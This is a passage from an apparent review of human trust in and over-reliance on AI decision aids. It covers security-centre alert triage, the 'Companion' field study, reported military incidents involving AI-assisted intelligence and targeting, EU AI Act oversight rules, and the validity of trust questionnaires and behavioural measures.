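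Another approach is to give people part of an explanation and let them work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this on 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting short texts, and found that partial explanations reduced over-reliance. According to *AI Watchdog*, however, showing part of a solution works better than giving no explanation but less well than showing the whole solution. We would expect this from the maze experiments, since a complete solution is usually easier to check than one with gaps.

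### When the analyst has only seconds

None of these experiments limited professional analysts to a few seconds. Rajhans's participants came closest, at 17 to 21 seconds per alert, but they worked on prepared cases with the evidence in front of them.

For such short decisions, the best-supported kind of explanation is a single fact the analyst can confirm at a glance, such as the hotel booking. A longer rationale takes time to read and may only make her more likely to agree. A confidence figure needs no reading time, but someone has to test it against real outcomes beforehand. Showing whether the alert is above or below an escalation threshold calculated in advance would also make sense, though nobody has yet tested this on analysts.

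Forcing designs are too slow to use on every alert. A 30-second delay on each of the 218 alerts in the earlier example would take 109 minutes, enough time for about 22 five-minute checks. Forcing designs are easier to justify for a small group of alerts where a wrong "harmless" verdict would do serious damage, such as those involving an administrator's account.

An analyst's approval adds little to the AI's verdict if she has no time to confirm even one fact. Bono recommends letting the AI close the emails it judges harmless, because analysts mostly agree with it, but automatic closure would have missed every malicious email the AI wrongly cleared. Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts caught 54% of those emails. They had time to open each email and look at its links, and would probably have caught fewer with only a few seconds per email.

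## What has happened in security centres and military operations?

Most of the experiments so far used prepared cases with known answers. Real operations show how people use an AI when their decisions have consequences, but it is often unclear afterwards who was right, or even exactly what the AI did.

### An AI companion in a university security centre

Two doctoral students worked shifts as analysts in a large university's security operations centre for 14 months, building an AI tool around the job as they learned it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how the other analysts used the tool, called "Companion", on live alerts during the last four months.

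An analyst gives the Companion the number of a ticket, the centre's record of an alert. A language model running on the centre's own hardware then checks whether the outside address has a bad reputation, searches the logs for the machine that contacted it and traces that machine to its owner. It drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. The Companion can only read data, so it cannot close a ticket or block an account. The analyst edits or discards the draft, then closes the ticket under her own name.

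In the first four weeks, analysts ran only about 1.4% of the centre's tickets through the Companion. The early drafts gave the results of each lookup as text, and analysts would not accept the text, although it was correct. One insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. The researchers then made the Companion attach a screenshot of the page behind each lookup, and its share of tickets reached 47.9% over the final four weeks. Other things changed too, including the layout of the reports and which analysts were on shift, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase.

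A language model can invent the result of a lookup, but separate software took these screenshots from the source's own page, so an analyst could confirm the result at a glance. This fits the maze experiments, in which explanations helped when checking them took much less effort than solving the problem.

However, a screenshot can't show that the evidence is relevant. In one case, the documentation attached to an alert mentioned a known piece of malware only as an example. The Companion looked it up and reported it as though it were on the machine in question, although nothing in the logs supported this. A screenshot of a genuine page about the malware would not have exposed the mistake. The analyst had to notice that the malware was unrelated to the case, and closed the ticket as harmless.

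Six analysts used the Companion on 108 tickets, and three of them handled 100 of those tickets. The table compares the verdicts in the Companion's drafts with those the analysts filed.

| Companion's verdict | Analyst filed "harmless" | Analyst filed "uncertain" | Analyst filed "malicious" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

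Analysts kept at least some of the draft's text on 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. On 34 tickets, they deleted the action it recommended. They based many of these changes on knowledge the Companion lacked. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as harmless, 15 involved the same kind of traffic, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices.

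Banstola and colleagues see this as evidence that analysts did not trust the Companion blindly. They also describe an analyst who asked where a suspicious web address in a draft had come from and found that the Companion had made it up. But nearly all the changes made the verdict less alarming. Analysts accepted all 38 "harmless" verdicts and chose a more serious verdict than the Companion's only twice. They may have been right every time, since most alerts are harmless. But nobody independently established which verdicts were correct, so the study cannot show whether analysts would have caught a wrong "harmless" verdict, which is usually the most damaging kind of error.

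Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's standing instructions. The median similarity between the draft and the filed report was 98.2% when they had done so and 69.8% under the original instructions. Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts become more comfortable trusting an AI as they shape its behaviour. They may be right, but a draft that already follows an analyst's preferred layout needs less editing whether or not she trusts it.

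The time savings are also uncertain. Two of the three main users closed tickets in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes. They had earlier estimated that the work took 10 to 20 minutes and about 15 minutes, respectively, by hand. The third took 20.6 minutes, which was within that analyst's estimate for complex tickets but well above the estimate of 8 minutes for routine ones. One analyst said "I don't work tickets without the Companion" near the end of the study, and had also said that it left more time for going into depth.

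Banstola and colleagues caution that the Companion was not officially approved. Analysts used it at their own risk, so some wariness was to be expected, and their trust might change if management formally adopted it. The managers had also restricted it to experienced analysts, who chose which tickets to give it. New recruits who were told to use the same tool on every alert might check its output much less.

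### Alert load and chatbots in other centres

Larger centres have far more to process. Ndichu and colleagues cite practitioners' reports of companies whose monitoring systems take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. Under this load, analysts may suppress whole categories of alerts, skim by severity or rely too heavily on the severity score a tool assigns. An attacker who learns which alerts a centre ignores can hide among them. Ndichu and colleagues found 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts, but only a small subset tested it in real operations.

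Many analysts already use general chatbots. Banstola and colleagues summarise a study by Singh and others, which examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts made over ten months, or only about seven per analyst per month. The analysts mostly asked for help interpreting technical data and improving their writing, and made the decisions themselves.

In a study by Kramer and others, also summarised by Banstola and colleagues, 18 analysts worked with 50 real security incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual mistakes. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the work took less effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent. Colleagues who receive a summary may never see the incident data, so they have to trust both the analyst and the model.

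### How trust passes between colleagues

Dorton and Harper (2022), in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, asked people in intelligence work about incidents in which they had gained or lost trust in an AI. They most often mentioned the AI's performance and the quality of its explanations. Trust also depended on how other people dealt with the AI, including its developers and those who used its output. An analyst may therefore trust a system because she trusts its developers, or hesitate to use it because her superiors doubt its output.

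The running tally from earlier, in which each success adds to *α* and each failure adds to *β*, can include this kind of influence. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) extended it in a model they call Trust Inference and Propagation. If a colleague trusts the AI more than the analyst does, she adds to *α*:

increase in *α* = *h* × *q* × (colleague's trust − her own trust)

Here *q* is how much she trusts the colleague and *h* is how much weight she gives others' opinions. If the colleague trusts the AI less than she does, she adds to *β* in the same way. For 15 pairs of people working with drones, the model fitted their trust ratings better than a version based only on each person's own experience.

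Suppose an analyst has never used an AI and starts with *α* = 2 and *β* = 2, so her trust is 0.5. A colleague whom she trusts at 0.8 tells her that he trusts the AI at 0.9. If *h* is 5, *α* rises by 5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.6, and her trust rises to 3.6/5.6, or 0.64. A second colleague then expresses the same view, which raises it to 0.70. But if the second colleague was only repeating what the first had told him, she has counted one person's experience twice. (These figures are invented.)

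In this way, a team could come to trust an AI that hardly any of its members have tested. Opinions can also be useful evidence, particularly when someone describes a specific failure. A colleague who hears "it gets credential alerts wrong when the log feed is down" learns when to doubt the AI, while hearing "it's very good" only makes her trust it more in general.

A person can also pass on an AI's conclusion without mentioning the AI. Readers then judge the conclusion by how much they trust the person or institution that sent it. On 26 of the 108 tickets at the university centre, analysts deleted the Companion's stated uncertainty before filing the report. That was reasonable if they had resolved the doubt themselves, but someone who reads only the final report can't tell whether they did.

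### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), based on four anonymous sources. Other outlets relay CNN's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it.

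An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

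The military prepared to intercept the ship. Menon's *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* cites two sources who said armed personnel were getting ready to board and two others who said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the AI-generated report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called the operation off. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

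CNN's account gives the outline of how the analyst used AI, but many details that bear on trust are not public.

| Step | What CNN's sources reported | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot | The analyst entered intelligence about the manifest | The exact question, and whether the answer expressed any doubt |
| Identifying the cargo | The chatbot combined open and classified sources | Which sources misled it, and whether the analyst checked them |
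| Writing the report | The analyst used AI to produce the standard format | Whether the draft lost any caveats |
| Preparing to board | Personnel were ready and aircraft were in the air | Whether anyone had sought separate confirmation |
| Stopping the operation | Officials looked more closely and found the error | What made them look, and how they found it |

CNN also could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

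The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the chatbot's conclusion as made up, but the chatbot might instead have misread a real document or matched the manifest to the wrong record. This matters for prevention because an analyst might expose an invented source by trying to open it, whereas a misread source would still exist.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the case an apparent textbook example of automation bias. This is a plausible inference, but nobody has reported whether the analyst also examined the underlying intelligence.

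The standard format probably made the error harder to notice. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that the format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officials seem to have learned of the chatbot's role only when they looked closely, which suggests that the report did not make it obvious. They may therefore have trusted the chatbot's answer as much as they normally trust an intelligence report.

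Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out where their data came from and how uncertain it was. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources.

An invented example shows how much can disappear when a writer leaves out uncertainty. Suppose there is a 70% chance that an entry on the manifest refers to a certain machine part. If it does, there is a 70% chance that the part is of a kind used in nuclear weapons work, and if so, a 70% chance that this shipment is meant for such work. Each step is likely, but the chance that all three hold is

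0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

An analyst who drops "probably" from each step ends up reporting as fact something that is more likely false than true. If two other offices copy the statement into their own briefings, a commander may see three matching documents that all come from one chatbot answer. This is the same problem as the faulty common feed described earlier, except that here people help spread the error.

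The military caught this error, but according to Schuler, CNN found that different organisations used different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources also described similar past errors. It would be unsafe to assume that someone will catch the next one. Officials had a strong reason to check again because boarding a Chinese ship is such a serious step, but they might not do so for a routine operation.

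### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Sources differ on the exact count. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility, but the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

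The best-supported explanation is that the military used outdated information. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and Just Security describes reports that a preliminary inquiry traced the strike to old target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that satellite images show separate entrances appearing between mid-2015 and early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017.

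At least one person seems to have known that the site was a school. The Decoder, drawing on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, describes a note identifying it as one, which the military missed. If so, someone in the organisation had the correct information, but it did not reach the people who needed it. Endsley had this kind of failure in mind when she objected to treating awareness as a property of a whole system.

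People disagree about AI's role. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system combined radar signals, imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into what a Pentagon official called a "common operating picture", and helped choose which unit should strike a target and how.

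Early accounts played down AI's part in the error. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike, which probably reflected a common human error. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported the same view from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that, contrary to many initial reports, a chatbot had apparently not played a decisive role in choosing the target.

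By September, a more critical account had emerged. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials described an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. The newsletter's headline goes further than its text by naming only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*.

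These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because over-relying on an AI is itself a human error. Whether people over-relied on Maven depends on what it displayed and what they did with it. If it recommended the site and someone approved the recommendation without checking, that was over-reliance in the strict sense. If people had already put the site on a target list and Maven only helped to plan the strike, they mistakenly trusted an old database entry, and might have done so without any AI. Members of Congress have asked whether a person verified the target, but Military Times reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation.

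There are no public official findings on this point. Investigators submitted their report to Central Command in April. In a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent, an official said that the delay since then was due to the need for further examination, and that the failures went back years and involved several layers. In late October, EconoTimes still described the role of AI as unresolved.

The Yeshiva World reports that the military and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Analysts also get more information from open sources, and the military has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases.

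More open-source information is probably the most useful of these changes, because analysts can check a database against a street map or a school's website. The automatic flags may help too, but they also introduce a risk of omission errors like those Skitka's students made. An analyst who gets used to seeing a warning beside doubtful targets may take the absence of a warning as evidence that a target is sound.

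### Patriot batteries in 2003

Official inquiries into two earlier accidents have published much more detail. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft was descending towards its base, and its flight path met the system's criteria for such a missile. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically but got no reply, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. They believed the missile was heading for them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to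 fire.

The crew had few other ways to check the classification. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only limited access to the wider air picture. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. A crew in this position could trust the system as much as its average performance justified and still be unable to tell that this case was an exception.

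The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so even very unlikely errors could be expected. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the war. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would have given about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its missile warnings would have been false.

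The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, and improving how air defence units share information. Similar problems can occur without an AI recommendation. In December 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Link 16, a data link that lets units share positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and the crew had tagged two friendly jets as "unknown". Air Force Times (2025) reports that investigators pointed to an "expectation and false belief" that the link and the identification system were working properly. The crew kept trusting the shared picture after it became less reliable, which is an example of what Lee and See call poor temporal specificity.

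### Speed and review

A Patriot crew that waits for certainty may die if the missile is real. In security centres the danger builds more slowly, but an intruder can still do more damage while an alert waits in the queue. An AI that handles routine work can also free time for careful thought, as one user of the Companion reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy of January 2026, which Schuler describes, aims to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster and calls for AI support from campaign planning to the execution of strikes.

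Supporters of slower review argue that speed is only useful if it serves the larger goal. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US and Israel, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Nearly nine months later, the war was still going on. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that targeting systems mostly serve to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The lack of a victory weakens the case for measuring success by the number of strikes, though it doesn't show that slower targeting would have done better.

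It is also uncertain whether AI makes strikes more precise. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose in that period. Other aspects of the campaign may have changed at the same time, so this does not prove that Maven caused the increase.

How much review is practical depends on how fast the situation can change. An incoming missile leaves operators a minute to decide, but the Minab school had been visible in satellite images for about a decade. Suppose that checking a building against recent images and public maps takes half an hour, which is a guess, since some targets would need far longer. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. That is substantial work but manageable for a major military, and much of it could be done before a war begins.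 Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command's failure to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder, he also said that targeting had withered as a career and that he could barely find people to do it as early as 2017. Faster software may worsen a shortage of skilled reviewers by giving them more to review.

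The ship was between these cases. It was moving, so officials could not wait indefinitely, but they had time to prepare a boarding party and launch aircraft. Someone could have gone back to the manifest during those preparations, which is what eventually happened. Requiring a second person to see the original evidence before anyone acted on an AI-assisted claim would have added little delay here. A security centre could not follow that rule for 218 alerts, so it would have to reserve it for actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse.

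*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike causes grave harm to civilians. A pause would stop people from relying on a system in the same way while the cause of an error is still unknown. It would also stop sound operations, possibly for months if the investigation moved as slowly as the one into Minab. A narrower pause, covering only targets that depend on the same kind of data, would stop fewer of them.

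### What European law asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much. The Act calls this tendency automation bias and singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions.

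The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date this would apply to most high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the date to December 2027 at the latest for these uses and August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. Which date applies depends on what the EU's legislators decided about that proposal.

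Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since Skitka's training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The duty to let people interpret and override the output may do more, provided they have the time and evidence to do so. Article 14 also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately verify a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. This resembles a second look at the ship's manifest and would help most if the two people did not simply read the same AI summary.

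The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have applied to a system like Maven even in Europe. Under its recitals, components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure. Many tools for sorting security alerts, perhaps including the Companion, would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

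## How is trust measured, and do the measures agree?

European law calls for some overseers to stay alert to over-reliance on AI. To check whether its analysts do so, an organisation needs to measure how much they trust their AI. Researchers measure trust by asking people questions, watching what they do, or recording bodily signals such as eye movements and brain activity. With each method, something other than trust can produce the same reading.

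| Reading | What researchers take it to show | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst gives 6 out of 7 for "I am confident in the system" | High trust | Politeness, the wording of the question, or confidence in the vendor |
| She accepts 95% of the AI's verdicts | Reliance, and often trust as well | A long queue, a manager's order, or having reached the same verdict herself |
| She rarely looks at the raw logs | Trust that the AI has read them correctly | Tiredness, experience, or another window covering the logs |
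| Her skin conducts electricity better when a verdict appears, because she is sweating | Distrust or unease | An alarming alert, a warm room or coffee |

Questionnaires come closest to measuring trust itself, because trust is an attitude. But analysts' behaviour matters more for security, because it determines whether an intruder gets in.

### A questionnaire built from words

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed the most popular trust questionnaire from a study of language, published as *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), with a journal version in 2000. They wanted to base the scale on what people mean by trust rather than on a researcher's theory. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (2023), a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, Razin and Feigh found that about 22% of experiments used this scale, more than any other.

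Jian and colleagues started with 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged which words were related to trust and described trust in their own words. After additions and deletions, the researchers had 96 words. Next, 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some considered trust in automated systems, some considered trust in other people, and some considered trust in general. Finally, 30 people rated the similarity of the 30 most relevant words, comparing them in 435 pairs. Ten of these people did this for automated systems.

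The researchers grouped similar words and wrote 12 statements to match. One group, which included "deception", "lie" and "phony", became "The system is deceptive". Another group became "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output".

Participants in these studies didn't use or rate a machine, so the words they associated with trust may not be the ones that distinguish a good alert tool from a bad one. For example, "loyalty" was among the five words most closely related to trust in automated systems, but an analyst would struggle to say whether one tool is more loyal than another.

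An expert review in the HRI Scale Database points out that Jian and colleagues tested words, but their finished scale consists of statements. Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. The reviewers also noted that the word groups behind the scale seem to match those for trust between people rather than trust in machines.

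Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the original scale skews towards positive ratings. One possible cause is that all five negative statements come before the seven positive ones. Someone who has just denied that a system is deceptive or harmful may feel committed to praising it. The skew alone doesn't prove this, but giving the same statements in random order to a second group would test it directly.

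A constant bias does little harm when researchers compare two groups who answered the same questions. It matters more when a manager reads an average of 5 out of 7 as proof that analysts trust a tool enough.

### Are trust and distrust opposites?

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites. For automated systems, words' average ratings for trust and for distrust had a correlation of −0.95, close to a perfect negative correlation of −1. Users of their 12-statement scale therefore often reverse the scores for the negative statements and average all the scores.

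But that correlation is across words, not people, and different people rated trust and distrust. It shows that words that suggest distrust, such as "betray", also suggest a lack of trust, but not that an analyst who trusts a system highly will have little distrust of it. She might find an AI accurate and still suspect that it sends her organisation's data to its maker.

*To Trust or Distrust AI* tested the scale on 1,485 people, who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then rated their trust. Their answers fitted two dimensions, trust and distrust, rather than one, and the paper argues for measuring both.

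The split could still be an effect of wording. Razin and Feigh warn that people tend to answer similarly worded statements alike, so researchers should be careful when two factors merely separate positive statements from negative ones. In this scale, every distrust statement is negative and every trust statement is positive, so the 12 statements alone can't show whether wording caused the split.

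Whichever explanation is right, a single average can hide large differences between analysts. An analyst who gave all 12 statements a 7 would score 4.5 after the reversal, and one who gave them all a 1 would score 3.5. Both scores look roughly neutral, although the first analyst expressed strong trust and strong distrust and the second expressed neither. Separate scores for trust and distrust would show the difference.

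### Sixty-two questionnaires

Razin and Feigh reviewed 173 experiments published up to June 2021 and identified 62 questionnaires. Nearly half the experiments used one of the 12 most popular questionnaires, but a third used questions the researchers had put together themselves. About one in eight asked a single question. A single question is quick to repeat between tasks, but the answers vary a good deal from one occasion to the next and can't be used to tell why trust is high or low.

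About a quarter of the questionnaires came with no published test of reliability (whether the answers are consistent) or validity (whether they measure what they should). Another quarter came with only Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to different questions go together. For *k* questions whose answers have an average correlation of *r*, its standardised form is

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

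Razin and Feigh recommend at least 0.8 for an established scale. But a questionnaire can pass that test while measuring two unrelated things. Suppose seven statements about trust correlate at 0.6 with one another, five about distrust do the same, and the two groups have no correlation at all. Of the 66 possible pairs, 31 are within a group, so the average correlation is 0.6 × 31/66, or about 0.28. Then

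alpha = (12 × 0.28) / (1 + 11 × 0.28) ≈ 0.82

Alpha is high here because there are many questions. It doesn't show that they all measure the same attitude.

The meta-analysis is more encouraging about concepts, because the better-tested questionnaires use different names for similar things. Razin and Feigh sorted the questionnaires' contents into ten common factors, such as faith in technology. Two experiments that both report "trust" may still have measured different factors. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) distinguishes expectations that a system is competent, that it follows laws and norms, and that it supports the person's own goals. An analyst could rate the same product high on competence and low on the other two.

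### What behaviour and bodily signals reveal

Researchers who measure behaviour usually record whether people accept a recommendation, change their answer to match it, override it or check it, and how long they take. This avoids the problem of question wording, but it measures reliance, and researchers must infer trust from that.

Accepting an AI's recommendations is weakest as evidence of trust when people have nothing to lose. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers with experiments on trust in AI. They identified vulnerability, positive expectations and an attitude as the essential elements of trust, and found that experiments often left some of them out. An online participant who earns the same fee whatever happens is hardly vulnerable to the AI's mistakes, and may accept its recommendations only because that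 is the quickest way to finish.

Researchers can record bodily signals continuously without interrupting the work. Gaze is the easiest to interpret because it shows which evidence a person has looked at. In the drone experiment by Wickens and colleagues, pilots looked at the gauges more often when their aid was prone to misses. That is good evidence about reliance because the pilots did the same task with different aids. In a live security centre, an analyst might look at the logs more often for many reasons, including a change in the kind of alert. Looking at a log also doesn't mean she has understood it.

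Heart rate and sweating increase with excitement and effort as well as doubt, so a serious alert could raise them whether or not the analyst believes the AI's verdict. These measures are more informative about trust if researchers compare her responses to similar alerts and vary only the AI's past performance.

Researchers can train a program to recognise patterns of brain activity that accompany high or low trust. They have to label the training examples using participants' own ratings or behaviour. If the labels come from a biased questionnaire, the program learns to predict biased answers. And if the labels come from either a questionnaire or behaviour, researchers can't use the program to decide which is right when the two disagree.

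### Why reported trust and reliance come apart

Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of AI recommendations in risky or uncertain decisions. They describe an experiment by Klingbeil and others in which people's trust ratings fell modestly after the AI made errors and their reliance fell even less. In another, by Fahnenstich and others, greater risk affected people's stated trust more than their reliance. The other four studies did not measure how reliance responded to errors.

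Two experiments are weak evidence for a general rule. It is also hard to say that reliance fell "less" than trust, because the two have no common unit. A one-point drop on a seven-point trust scale isn't obviously larger or smaller than a ten-percentage-point drop in the share of recommendations people accept.

Cases where trust ratings and reliance plainly conflict are more convincing. Students in Skitka's experiment underrated their aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues rated a consistently wrong assistant as unreliable, but most then adopted its next answer. In the Mars experiment, reliance improved but trust ratings did not change significantly.

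A rational analyst's decisions would not track her trust exactly, because trust changes by degrees and she can only escalate or dismiss an alert. Suppose that under the cost rule, she should escalate any alert with more than a 9.1% chance of being an attack. If her trust in "harmless" verdicts falls from 99% to 92%, she should still dismiss those alerts, but after a further, smaller drop to 90%, she should escalate all of them.

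Workload also makes the two measures disagree. Researchers can account for this by recording the queue length at each decision and comparing decisions made under similar workloads.

Workplace rules have a similar effect. If a centre requires analysts to justify every override in writing but lets them accept the AI's verdict without explanation, they will probably accept more verdicts. If a manager forbids them to close alerts based on the AI's verdict alone, the same analysts will look distrustful. In both cases, the logs reflect the rules more than the analysts' opinions of the AI.

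People may also rely on a system because they have no alternative. The student who turned to AI at two in the morning had nobody else to ask, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little access to the wider air picture. Someone in that position may rely on a system even if she thinks it is only slightly better than guessing.

The timing of the questions matters too. The two analysts in the tally example finished with the same trust, so they would score the same on a questionnaire at the end, although they had probably relied on the AI quite differently along the way. People who learn the outcomes before they answer may also misremember how much they trusted the AI at the time.

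Researchers could avoid this by asking the analyst after each verdict, before the outcome is known, "How likely is it that this verdict is right?" Her answer gives them a number to compare with the AI's accuracy. But the question may prompt her to examine a verdict she would otherwise have accepted without thinking.

### Trust in what?

An analyst who agrees that "the system is reliable" may mean that the model's verdicts are usually right, that the software never freezes, or that the vendor provides good support. She may also be thinking of the colleague who recommended the product. If an analyst disagrees with the statement, the remedy depends on which of these she has in mind, since retraining the model won't help if her complaint is about the vendor.

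People asked about trust also have different concerns. Razin and Alexander, writing for testers of military systems, note that an operator needs to understand what a system can do and when, while the public may care more about whether it is fair. Regulators need different evidence before they approve a system. Razin and Alexander add that vendors generally have an interest in raising trust as high as possible, whereas testers should try to find out whether that trust is deserved.

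*Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this confusion can spread when reviewers combine studies. The team read 86 papers on people working with AI and recorded who did what in each. Trust in such a study may mean trust in the AI, human teammates, the mixed team or the organisation that deployed the system. In 27 of the papers, one person worked with one AI, but 14 of these described their results in terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination". A reviewer who searched for those words could mistake evidence about one person taking advice for evidence about how colleagues work together.

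Only 20 of the 86 papers Shi and colleagues reviewed specified who could see the AI's output. This is a serious gap for research on shared awareness, because agreement between two analysts means less if both have seen that output. The review selected papers to cover varied arrangements, so the proportion may not hold for the field as a whole.

*The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues, 2022) questions whether a single number can represent trust. Nobody has established what separates a 5 from a 6 on a seven-point scale, or whether that step is as large as the one from 4 to 5. People could also give the same score to an AI whose failure would cause a short delay and to one whose failure could kill someone.

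Their main example is a clinic where an AI looks for small fractures in X-rays. A doctor discusses its finding with a patient, who may have no opinion of the AI but trusts the doctor to use it well. Engineers and surgeons deal with the same AI in other ways. A trust rating from the doctor alone would leave out most of these relationships. Similarly, a rating from one analyst would leave out the commanders who receive that analyst's AI-assisted reports.

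Benk and colleagues propose two approaches. The first is to measure trust in every relationship and combine the results, perhaps as a weighted average. This would help locate a weak link only if researchers kept the separate scores. If an analyst rates her trust in the AI at 6 out of 7 and a colleague who depends on her reports rates his trust in them at 2, the average of 4 describes neither person's trust. The second, more radical approach is to stop measuring trust and study things that are easier to define, such as whether an explanation is useful or how people resolve a disagreement with the AI. Neither approach had been tested when they wrote.

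### A scorecard from intelligence work

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) is a checklist for designing and rating AI tools. Its developers based it on the standards that American intelligence agencies use to judge their analysts' reports. The nine criteria include whether a tool identifies its sources, explains its uncertainty, separates data from conclusions and considers alternatives. A tool earns 1 to 4 points on each criterion, for a total of 9 to 36.

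Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested the scorecard with professionals. They built two tools, each with a fuller version designed to score well and a barer one designed to score badly. With the first tool, 146 airport security officers judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The second tool summarised documents for 23 intelligence analysts, who investigated a fictional terrorist threat and wrote a report.

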